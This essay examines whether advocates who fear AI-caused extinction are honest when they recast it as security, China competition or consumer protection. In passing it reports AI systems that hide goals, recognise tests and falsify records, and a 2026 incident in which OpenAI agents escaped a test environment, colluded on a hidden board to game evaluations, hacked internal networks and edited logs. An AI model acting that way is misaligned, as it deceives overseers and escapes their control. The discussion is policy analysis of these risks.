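# Presenting extinction-level AI concerns as national security, competition or consumer protection: is it honest?

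## What is being recast, by whom, and for which audiences

Existential risk from artificial intelligence, which policy writers often call extinction risk, is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some of the people who draft AI bills, advise legislators or write for think tanks believe the risk is real, and some of them argue for their proposals on other grounds, such as biological weapons, rivalry with China or harm to children. Critics call this concealment, while defenders say it is the ordinary practice of putting a concern in terms that a busy official will listen to.

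### The concern

The central worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI until he resigned, gave a Senate subcommittee a short version of the argument in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said OpenAI and Anthropic are racing towards superintelligence, by which he meant AI that beats the best humans at everything while running faster and costing less. He said they plan to get there by having AI do the research that improves AI, and he guessed there was a 50% chance that they manage it by the end of 2028. People would then oversee these systems roughly as a board of directors oversees a company, except that every employee would be an AI and the board would depend on AI-written explanations of what was going on.

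Current AI systems sometimes pursue goals their developers didn't give them, and sometimes hide it. Kokotajlo expects developers to get worse at noticing this. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out, but he thinks they are losing that option. Models that are better than people at hacking could also falsify the records of what they did. A fault that developers catch today might go unnoticed in a much more capable system until nobody could correct it.

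Much of this is forecast. Kokotajlo offers his date as a guess, and his short talk did not cover how a system that nobody can correct would lead to everyone's death. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the bigger danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The same article quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Scher put the median view among surveyed AI researchers at "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone. That is an advocate's loose summary, and a survey of opinion measures how worried researchers are, not the size of the danger. Still, a policy adviser with no technical training has to rely on somebody's judgment,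 and many specialists are worried.

Others come to the view through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members prioritise existential risk. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton writes that the arguments of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, appealed to effective altruists, some of whom went on to fund or found research centres on AI risk. Sexton adds that not all effective altruists expect disaster, though most think the possibility deserves research. Who pays for policy staff later became controversial.

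### How sayable it has been in Washington

Before 2023, extinction from AI was a marginal subject in Washington, and the first time it came up at a White House press briefing, people in the room laughed. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (30 March 2023), a reporter asked about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Jean-Pierre answered with the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on safety, civil rights and civil liberties. The reporter then read out a MIRI expert's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Jean-Pierre laughed too, said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him "for the drama". Another reporter, returning to an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".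 This was only one exchange, but any staff member who watched it could see that raising the subject might get them laughed at.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the preamble, the statement was brief because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and the organisers wanted to open up discussion.

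By June 2025 members of Congress were raising the concern themselves, though at a hearing on another subject, which the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who had expected a routine hearing on competition but called it the "most AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across all abilities.) Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any state's loss of control, America's included, could produce an AI that the whole world would have to deal with, according to *Washington is waking up to AGI* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The shift was partial. Sexton's memo, from about the same time, still placed "doomers" on the fringe and called regulation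 meant to slow AI "a fool's errand", even as it asked federal agencies to prepare for rogue AI.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart set up a hidden message board and worked out together how to get through evaluation tasks that they could not pass. They also tried to hack OpenAI's internal networks and edited access logs to cover their tracks. Nobody died, and the incident is no evidence that such systems could kill everyone. But part of the loss-of-control argument had been a thought experiment, and senators could now ask about a real event.

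On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic and posted a thread saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing" in the press to sound sensible and express fear in private. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Both men said that current models pose no extinction threat. Hubinger's reply confirms that people at Anthropic hold the belief. The only evidence for the couched phrasing is Coxon's report of private conversations, and at least some executives had already signed a statement in 2023 that used the word extinction.

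Within weeks the subject was prominent in national politics. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, the first such call from a prominent American politician according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 14 September President Trump told a technology conference by telephone that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax, though he also said "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax*. The same article mentions the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, who backs the bill, defended it by saying that humans must be able to turn off every model and agent. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a closed session on 16 September at which senators of both parties would hear from Hinton. Kokotajlo testified two weeks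 later.

An official who mentioned extinction in early 2023 risked looking foolish, while one who mentions it in late 2026 is no longer alone but risks looking partisan. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump grouped the fear with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking it.

### Camps and audiences

The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" don't cover every camp in the AI safety debate. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from the public radio station KBIA, identifies seven. Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible to improve medicine, productivity and living standards. The tech right, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, shares that aim and also wants American dominance over China. The populist right, whose loudest voice is Steve Bannon, worries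 about jobs, children, religion and the power of technology companies.

Safetyists, including Hinton and Kokotajlo, fear catastrophe or extinction. Effective altruists largely share this fear. KBIA distinguishes them as the funders, but that distinction does not hold up well because KBIA also counts Yudkowsky as an effective altruist. The AI ethics camp, whose best-known figure is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wants attention on bias, surveillance and exploited workers, and some in it see talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms. The last group sees AI as a powerful but normal technology and rejects both utopian and dystopian stories.

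An advocate who fears extinction and needs votes must therefore win over people who want different things from AI policy. The tech right will listen to an argument about China, the populist right to one about children, and the ethics camp to one about accountability. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave Democrats similar advice in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He said they might do well to align their proposals with a March 2026 White House framework on children, electricity costs, intellectual property and censorship, but that it would be difficult to convince constituents that such a bill addresses all their concerns.

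### Three frames

A frame is the kind of reason in which someone presents a policy. Extinction concerns usually travel in one of three.

The national security frame treats AI as something that hostile states, terrorists or criminals could use or steal. For example, TVW describes a current voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) before release. One official may want this screening to find out whether a model helps with weapons, while another may want someone outside the company to look for signs that a model hides its goals, and the screening could be much the same in both cases.

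In the China frame, the danger is that a rival gets ahead. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in June 2025, would stop the federal government from using Chinese models such as DeepSeek. This frame can change the concern it is used to present. At a June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight machines that have escaped all control, then warned that China wants to dominate AGI in order to "surveil and suppress us" (U.S. Congress, 2025). A machine that nobody controls is a different danger from one that Beijing controls, and it calls for different policies. Fear of a Beijing-controlled machine is a reason to go faster, and Trump cites the race with China against any slowdown. But Krishnamoorthi also told the hearing that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know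 it is safe.

The consumer protection frame, which also covers other near-term harms, presents AI as a product that injures people now. Sexton's memo proposes a "right to contest AI" where a biased system threatens someone's civil rights, for instance in lending. Such a right would do little against loss of control, so a person worried about extinction would support it for its own merits or to build an alliance. But a speaker can also use this frame while stating the fear of extinction openly. On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that an unsafe toy would cause an uproar and that health inspectors would close a restaurant that made its customers sick. He then said that experts warn this product could "wipe out all of humanity", as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported.

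### The aide's memo

The harder cases are those in which advocates don't mention their larger fear. Suppose a Senate aide believes AI may well end humanity. She proposes that developers report large training runs, the long computations that produce new models, to the government. In her memo to the senator, she leaves out extinction and gives two other reasons, both of which she believes: such a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and China might steal it.

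Whether the aide's reasons are true depends on evidence about models, weapons and spies, and if they are true, they support the rule no matter who offers them. Whether she is honest in giving them depends partly on whether she believes them. She does, but a colleague who wrote the identical memo while thinking the bioweapons danger was hype would not be honest. A rough test of whether these reasons also motivate her is whether she would push for the reporting rule just as hard if the laboratories became impossible to rob and their models proved useless for biology. If she would, something else is driving her. The answer can be a matter of degree, since she might still have backed the rule, but less eagerly, if bioweapons had been her only concern.

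Because of the gap, a senator who thinks the rule is about bioweapons may agree to exempt models trained without biological data. The aide will resist the exemption, and the senator will not understand why.

Public argument about AI regularly confuses whether the danger is real, whether speakers believe in it, and why they raise it, and the accusations come from more than one side. Sacks, in Basu's account, attributes AI alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", which is a claim about motive. Coxon insists that the fear is no "marketing stunt", which is a claim about belief and motive. Both claims could be correct whether or not the danger is real. Kokotajlo proposed checking the companies' motives by their conduct, since their progress towards automated research will visibly slow if they mean what they say about slowing down.

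Judging the memo requires three more terms. Lying is asserting what you believe to be false in order to make someone believe it. Misleading by implication is saying only true things in a way that leads the listener to a false conclusion. Withholding is leaving something unsaid without creating a false belief.

The aide has not lied, because she believes every sentence she wrote. It would have been a lie to add that these were her only reasons, even with the same facts about weapons and theft. Whether she has misled the senator or merely withheld something depends on what he takes the list to be. He comes away with a false belief about her if he reads it as her own reasons for wanting the rule, but not if he reads it as the best case he could make for the rule in public. A memo can be read either way, but an employer has more right to expect his adviser's own reasons than a stranger has to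 expect a pressure group's from its leaflet. He can also ask her whether there is anything else behind the proposal, and she would then be lying if she said no.

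## Whether leaving out extinction amounts to lying: the 2023 dispute among AI safety advocates

The aide believes every sentence of her memo. In autumn 2023, the AI safety advocates Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued that believing what you say is not enough to make you honest. Their post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused a large part of their own movement of lying to the public. Both men helped found Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and they were writing for people who mostly shared their fear of extinction.

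### The charge

They began with reasoning that, by their account, too many people had admitted to following. According to this reasoning, stopping progress towards AGI would be best, but it won't happen, so an advocate should push for something achievable. Anyone who voices a view outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that respectable people can hold in public, will lose the standing to push for it. The advocate should therefore be tactical about what he says but never tell an outright lie.

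Leahy and Alfour rejected the last step, writing that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, whatever you intend and however it feels. They also claimed that many people in AI safety privately think AGI progress would already have stopped in a saner world, and that there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies if it doesn't stop. According to them, these people haven't said so publicly and talk much more about other things. If Leahy and Alfour are right on both points, many people in AI safety are liars.

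Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP, in which an AI company commits to stronger safeguards, or to stopping, as its models become more dangerous. They wrote that people who privately wanted a halt had loudly endorsed these policies, so when the two of them called for a halt, others told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Their complaint that tactical silence had made people who spoke plainly look isolated holds up whether or not one accepts their definition of lying.

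As a remedy, Leahy and Alfour proposed a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters. They imagined Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano, issuing a press release stating that a sane world would stop all AGI progress and that there is otherwise more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. Safety staff at the laboratories would repeat the statement, then any laboratory heads who agreed, and the signatories would coordinate against whoever kept racing. Leahy and Alfour admitted that people who spoke up would suffer for it at first. They thought one should be honest even when honesty seems to raise the chance of doom, because concealment misleads potential allies and teaches junior staff to conceal things too.

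In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, one of the pair answered objections and defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. On this definition people can lie by accident, and some lies are fine, such as those told to a murderer at the door, in a bluffing game, or to strangers prying into one's private life. These concessions are sensible, but they weaken the accusation, because showing that the aide's memo is a lie is then not enough to show that she did anything wrong.

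### Whether the accused held the belief

Leahy and Alfour had accused Christiano of "the loudest silence". Christiano replied under the post that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that catastrophic risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this looked costly and politically hard.

Another commenter roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35%. He thought an executive order pausing the scaling of models in 2024 would reduce it to 25%, a good regulator enforcing something like RSPs to 5%, and a worldwide halt of ten years or more, starting with chip production, to 3%. Someone with these estimates is very frightened, yet has good reason to campaign for the regulator rather than the executive order. He conceals nothing by doing so, though he would be leaving out something large if he never mentioned the 35%.

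Leahy and Alfour conflated the belief that AI could kill everyone with the belief that governments should stop it now. A person can hold the first without the second. A third commenter drew the same distinction. He said that he would press a magic button to halt AGI progress for fifty years, but that a generic government pause would be bad policy. He wanted people to be open about the danger, and he pointed out that the heads of the AI labs had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

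The post drew similar objections on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Alfour had also published it. One reader wrote that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 and is dishonest only if he misreports what he would prefer. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or the laboratories believed the proposed press release, and worried that the new norm would turn ordinary disagreement into an accusation of secret dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour's evidence came from private conversations, which nobody else can check.

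The account closest to the aide's case came from a commenter who had talked with policy staff while evaluating a grant. A central example, he wrote, was people promoting rules for frontier models on the ground that AI could help create biological weapons. He thought they sincerely believed in this danger, but guessed that most feared an AI takeover more. He didn't count the omission as a lie, since people in politics leave out much of what they think. He would count it as a lie if someone asked them directly and they gave a lower risk than they believed. He guessed that many of them would do that, though he said he had no specific evidence.

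### The view from Washington

Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ discussed the charge soon afterwards in a written dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but after moving to Washington she had more sympathy for the people they were accusing.

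She had heard secondhand that a congressional office took at least one person less seriously after they raised existential risk. Other staff members had told her, without citing cases, that the subject would be poorly received. This is weak evidence that raising the subject hurts advocates, and she said it hadn't changed her mind much, because she already expected most people to find the subject weird.

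OliviaJ's other reason was the length of the explanation. To get from extinction to a rule on reporting training runs, a staff member has to accept each step of the loss-of-control argument, and then that the government should know who is training what. Any of these steps could take up a whole meeting. She was often tempted to mention her real motivation briefly and then talk about the true concerns closest to the policy, usually terrorists, foreign adversaries, bioweapons and cyberattacks.

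She also described a problem she called the missing mood, which mentioning extinction doesn't solve. Advocates tend to say that AI has immense potential and immense risks, that China might misuse it or that it might get out of control, and that policy should balance innovation and safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but "it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die." Officials may then mention catastrophic risk in their press releases without taking seriously that their adviser sees a 10% chance of it. But she noted that advisers who sound grave are sometimes ridiculed and dismissed.

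Habryka could forgive people for not explaining their fears to someone with no background in them, and he had the same trouble with contractors and donors. He was much less forgiving of people who asked others to hide their connections to effective altruism. Several people had told him that effective altruists in Washington recruited one another into important policy posts, asked for silence about their personal ties, and punished those who talked. OliviaJ had encountered a milder form of this outside Washington. A few people in AI governance said they would downplay their friendship with her if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same. She felt they would treat her as disloyal for telling the truth.

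Asking others to stay silent is worse than staying silent oneself, because people can then no longer find out by asking someone else. OliviaJ's working rule was to be honest about one's associations if asked, never to ask others to downplay them, and otherwise to feel free not to bring them up. Habryka accepted secrecy when people seriously feared that others would act unreasonably, as with gay people facing prejudice or dissidents under a dictatorship, but not when they merely thought others' suspicions were mistaken. He didn't think effective altruists could use this justification after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors, and he predicted a McCarthy-like backlash if the public discovered hidden ties.

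Both speakers also thought that Conjecture had done what it accused others of. According to Habryka, Conjecture had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would interfere with Conjecture's private diplomacy. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different version from Conjecture. If Habryka's account is right, Conjecture had felt the same temptation as those it accused, but that does not weaken its argument.

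### What a reason implies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people convey more than their words mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating by giving as much information as the conversation needs, saying what she believes, keeping to the point and speaking clearly. When a remark seems to fall short, they work out what she must mean. Grice called this implied meaning an implicature. In his best-known example, a tutor's reference for a philosophy student mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance, so the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy.

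Silence can also imply something, but only where a cooperative speaker would have spoken. One commenter used Grice to object to Leahy and Alfour's definition. He takes iron supplements once a week, and he argued that he isn't deceiving people he hasn't told, even though they will predictably assume that he doesn't take them. Extinction is different, since most people would expect someone who feared it to mention it. But a senator who has never heard of loss of control won't conclude from his aide's silence that she rejects the idea. He is more likely to assume, wrongly, that bioweapons are what she fears most.

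Whether a reason sounds like the speaker's main reason depends largely on the question she is answering. If the senator asks "Why do you want this rule?", he will expect her answer to include whatever matters most to her. If he asks "What can I tell my colleagues?", he wants arguments, and she can leave out her own motives. Her role matters too. People don't take a defence lawyer's closing speech as a list of the lawyer's private beliefs, because they know the lawyer chose the arguments to win.

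Grice also noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. "Here are two reasons, though neither is what worries me most" is a strange line for a memo, but it is consistent. A speaker can't cancel what she has asserted without taking it back. This gives a test for whether a false idea came from the sentence itself or from its context.

Jennifer Saul uses the same division to separate lying from misleading in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). Many people think misleading is the lesser wrong. In an old story, pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where Athanasius was, and he truthfully told them that Athanasius was not far away.

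Saul denies that misleading is in itself better than lying. She imagines a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. Her visitor saw him yesterday, in good health, but knows that he has since been killed. In Saul's view, answering "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" is no better than answering "He's fine". If she is right, Leahy and Alfour did not need to stretch the word "lying", because they could have blamed their colleagues just as much for misleading people. If she is wrong, their definition makes misleading look worse than it is. Either way, they needed to show that particular listeners had come away with a false belief.

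### The memo, four ways

Suppose first that the aide lists bioweapons and Chinese theft and doesn't mention extinction. She hasn't lied, and she has misled the senator only if he asked for her own view, because he will then take the list as her ranking of the dangers. This is the most common version, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it is honest because they don't know what he asked.

Now suppose she writes "The reason for this bill is that AI could help someone build a biological weapon." The word "the" implies that no other reason has similar weight. She can't naturally add "and there is a bigger one", as she could after listing two reasons. She could argue that "the reason for this bill" might mean the official justification, which the sponsors agreed on and will put in the preamble. If they did agree on it, the sentence is true and any competent senator will understand it that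 way. But if she drafted the bill herself because she feared losing control of AI, the sentence is false in its natural sense, and she is lying if she means him to take it in that sense.

In the next version the senator asks "Is any of this about AI taking over?" and she replies "What I'm focused on is what terrorists could do with these models." He will take this as a no, though her words are true only in the sense that the memo focuses on terrorists. She can no longer use the excuse that he had no interest in the subject, since he has just raised it. This is worse than leaving extinction out, and if Saul is right it is about as bad as a lie. She could also say "I'd rather stick to the arguments in the memo." This is awkward coming from an employee, but it doesn't mislead him, because he can see that she is holding something back. The commenter who had spoken with policy staff advised people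 in this position to prepare an answer that would be both honest and safe for their work.

Finally, suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% and tells him it is about 1%. That is a lie on anyone's definition. Saying "there's some chance" is literally true, but people who think something is fairly likely don't usually describe it that way, so he will guess a much lower figure. OliviaJ objected to this in the dialogue, citing someone who says there is some chance of catastrophe while thinking it overwhelmingly likely. An aide who is unsure can give a range, but giving only the bottom of it would also mislead him.

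Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 comes close to this last version. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman hadn't revealed his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission. Altman's phrase understates extinction, but the committee had just heard Blumenthal read the stronger one aloud. Two weeks later Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

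### "I do not know"

The most disputed example was an answer from Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. He had earlier led White House policy on technology and national security. On 8 March 2023, three weeks before reporters laughed about extinction at the White House, he testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs at a hearing published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). His opening statement covered cyber weapons, disinformation, biological weapons and competition with China.

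For his last question, the chairman, Gary Peters, mentioned the "apocalyptic, scary stories" people tell about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked each witness what risks it posed and how likely it was in the near future. Alexandra Reeve Givens, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, left the likelihood to others because she never wants "to make a prediction on a congressional panel". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that AGI didn't keep him up at night and that he worried about people going to jail because of software errors. Matheny, who spoke last, said, "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question." He then listed steps he thought important whether AGI was near or far: setting standards with outside tests or audits, tracking where large amounts of computing power go and keeping it from countries without democratic ethical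 standards, and making the policy community better informed.

Habryka criticized Matheny's answer in the comments on Leahy and Alfour's post. People often defend advocates' silence by saying they would be honest if asked directly, but Habryka thought Matheny had been asked directly and had answered evasively. He thought the answer poorly summarized what he took Matheny's beliefs to be, and was the kind that leaves people with a wrong idea of what experts think. He was unsure whether to call it a lie. Another commenter was disappointed by the answer but thought "lie" was a stretch.

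The hearing record weakens part of the accusation. Habryka first reported the question as "how concerned should we be about catastrophic risks from AI?" Peters did ask Matheny "How concerned should we be about that?", but he meant AI systems used to find biological or chemical weapons, and Matheny answered him directly. The AGI question was vaguer and had two parts, one of them about when AGI would arrive. Nobody could say that in March 2023, so "I do not know" was a truthful answer to that part. Matheny also didn't play down the danger, and he gave the senators a reason to act without waiting for a forecast.

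Matheny did leave half the question unanswered. He could have said what might go wrong without knowing when AGI will come, and Peters had made that easy by mentioning the apocalyptic stories himself. Whether the omission misled anyone depends on what Matheny believed. His 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* shows that he knew the subject, but it gives no estimate for AI, and Habryka was relying on his own impression of Matheny's views. If Matheny had no settled view, his answer was fair. If he privately thought the risk was one in five, he was like a doctor who thinks a lump has a one-in-five chance of being cancer and tells the patient "I don't know", which is true but leaves the patient less worried than he should be.

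### The onion test

In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch (2022) had already proposed a rule for keeping things private without deceiving anyone. They compare a person or an organisation to an onion, with more private information in each inner layer. Each layer may hide what is further in but must not mislead people about it. As you get to know someone better, you may learn new things, but the kind of thing you learn shouldn't shock you. Someone passes the test if they say "I usually treat my health information as private" and you later learn that they have gout and diabetes. Someone fails if they ask to take notes on a conversation and then mock every point in a group chat that includes your acquaintances.

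The aide could pass by adding one sentence to her memo: "I also worry about longer-term risks, including losing control of these systems, and can say more if useful." The senator would then know he can ask for more, and the explanation can wait until he does, which deals with OliviaJ's problem of length.

Whether an omission passes the test depends on what the listener already expects, as Messinger and Critch say. If mocking group chats are normal, nobody has to mention them. In a city where everyone assumes that advocates hide their motives, almost any concealment would pass, because no one would be shocked. The rule works best among people who trust each other. A cynical senator would excuse the aide for the same silence that would shock a trusting senator.

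Signposts can also mislead. A LessWrong reviewer of *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* imagined someone saying that he usually keeps his finances private. Some listeners would think he was poor and others that he was rich. The reviewer might guess wrongly that he was poor, keep offering to pay for his dinner, and be annoyed to learn he was rich. Similarly, a senator who reads "longer-term risks" might think of unemployment. To prevent this, an aide has to say what kind of risk she means, which gives up much of the secrecy she wanted.

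Messinger added that drawing attention to a secret may reveal that it exists. The usual solution is to refuse to confirm or deny anything even when there is nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing. In *Meta-Honesty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody can do this consistently, because there are too many possible situations in which they might have something to hide. An aide who declined to discuss motives only when AI takeover came up would soon reveal that she was hiding something.

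The test also works better for what someone believes than for how strongly they believe it. If the aide's memo includes the extra sentence, the senator won't be shocked to learn that she worries about losing control of AI. He may still be shocked to learn that she puts the chance at one in three and would give up the bioweapons argument entirely to keep the bill covering models trained without biological data.

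## Translating AI risk for security officials: "Superintelligence Strategy" and the renamed safety institutes

Advisers who leave out extinction can defend the omission, whatever they were asked, because choosing what an official needs to hear is part of their job. An epidemiologist warning of a coming epidemic tells the finance minister about sick pay and lost output, and the defence minister how many soldiers will be fit for duty, though she may care most about the people who will die. Neither minister has reason to complain, because each can act only through his own department and she has told him what it needs to know.

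Someone who fears losing control of AI can say so when she talks to a security official about weapons, spies and rival states. The official has staff, money and legal powers to deal with those threats, but his ministry probably has no office for preventing human extinction.

### What an adviser owes

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke compares advising a government with helping a visitor find dinner. An issue advocate sends the visitor to one restaurant, while an honest broker lists the restaurants and lets him choose. Pielke accepts both roles but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim only to report the science while using it to push the policy they already want. By this standard, an adviser may argue for an AI rule and pick the arguments that suit her listener, as long as he knows she is arguing for the rule.

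According to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer in the analysis of nuclear risk, thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with estimating the risk, and that others, who take account of public attitudes, decide how much of it to accept. This counts against leaving extinction out, because an adviser who omits the largest risk on her list because the official might not take it seriously has made part of his decision for him.

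Neither principle settles how much an adviser may leave out. Suppose an engineer believes a dam is about to burst and flood a valley. She has to warn the commander of an air base there, and she talks about his runway because runways are his job. She has translated the danger well if he moves his planes and people to high ground, but she has failed if he orders sandbags, even though what she said about the runway was true.

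A fair translation should give the listener roughly the right idea of how big the danger is, how it ranks among the other dangers he hears about, and what it would take to deal with it. The engineer can do this without mentioning the town. The commander may still decide to stay because he has other things to weigh, and that wouldn't mean she had translated badly.

### Loss of control as a quarrel between states

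*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the most ambitious attempt so far to describe loss of control of AI in the language of defence ministries. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments should treat advanced AI as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology. It describes threats from rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that nobody controls. It says people could lose control gradually, as companies and armies come to depend on systems they can't switch off, or suddenly, if someone releases a capable agent without safeguards. They could also lose it during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research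 entirely. To show how fast this might go, the paper imagines an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The paper expects that anyone who tried this at full speed with today's safeguards would lose control.

"Superintelligence Strategy" then translates AI risk into a security threat between states. Suppose China learns that the United States is close to building superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, China will be at their mercy. If they lose control, China is in danger along with everyone else. Either outcome gives China a reason to stop the project, so it doesn't have to work out which is more likely. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

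China would also have the means. It could spy on the developers, quietly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on the datacentre's cooling or power supply, or even bomb it. Burying a datacentre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. Since each side can expect the other to wreck a dangerous project, each has reason to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers and want governments to make it safer by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, opening projects to inspection and building datacentres far from cities. They deny that they are advocating attacks.

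The fear that AI could wipe out humanity has become a question familiar to defence ministries, about what a rival's AI project might do to their country and whether they could stop it.

### How much of the fear came through

The full paper is blunt about the size of the danger. It includes the possibility of human extinction and repeatedly uses the word "omnicide", the killing of everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues are clearly worried about more than terrorists. They warn that leaders in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They would rather keep that chance near three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

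An official who read only the abstract of "Superintelligence Strategy" might well miss the concern about extinction. The abstract covers hackers, engineered viruses and conflict between great powers, and leaves out loss of control. The executive summary includes loss of control, as something that "jeopardizes the security of all states", but doesn't say that everyone might die. This matters because busy people read summaries. However, the first item in the bibliography is the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety also referred to "existential threats" in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarised the strategy for general readers and recommended the long version to policy professionals. The abstract understates the danger, but it doesn't hide Hendrycks's concern, which had been public for almost two years and which a minister's assistant could have found in minutes.

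The ranking of the three threats is harder to make out. "Superintelligence Strategy" lists loss of control last and calls it the least understood, but adds that it could be severe enough to "permanently undermine national security", which is an odd way to describe human extinction. The paper is clearer about what would follow if the United States launched a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The typical outcome would be extreme escalation with China, and the worst would be omnicide. Officials can use that ranking because it separates the likely outcome from the worst one.

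An official who accepted the deterrence argument but thought loss of control was nonsense could still support sabotaging a rival's project, since he would fear the rival's success. But he would have no reason to fear his own country's success, and if he found a way to protect an American project from attack, he would want to go ahead with it. Only someone who believes in loss of control has a reason to hold back when nobody can stop him. "Superintelligence Strategy" does warn about loss of control, and it opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. An adviser who borrowed its argument but left out loss of control to save time would be recommending a different policy.

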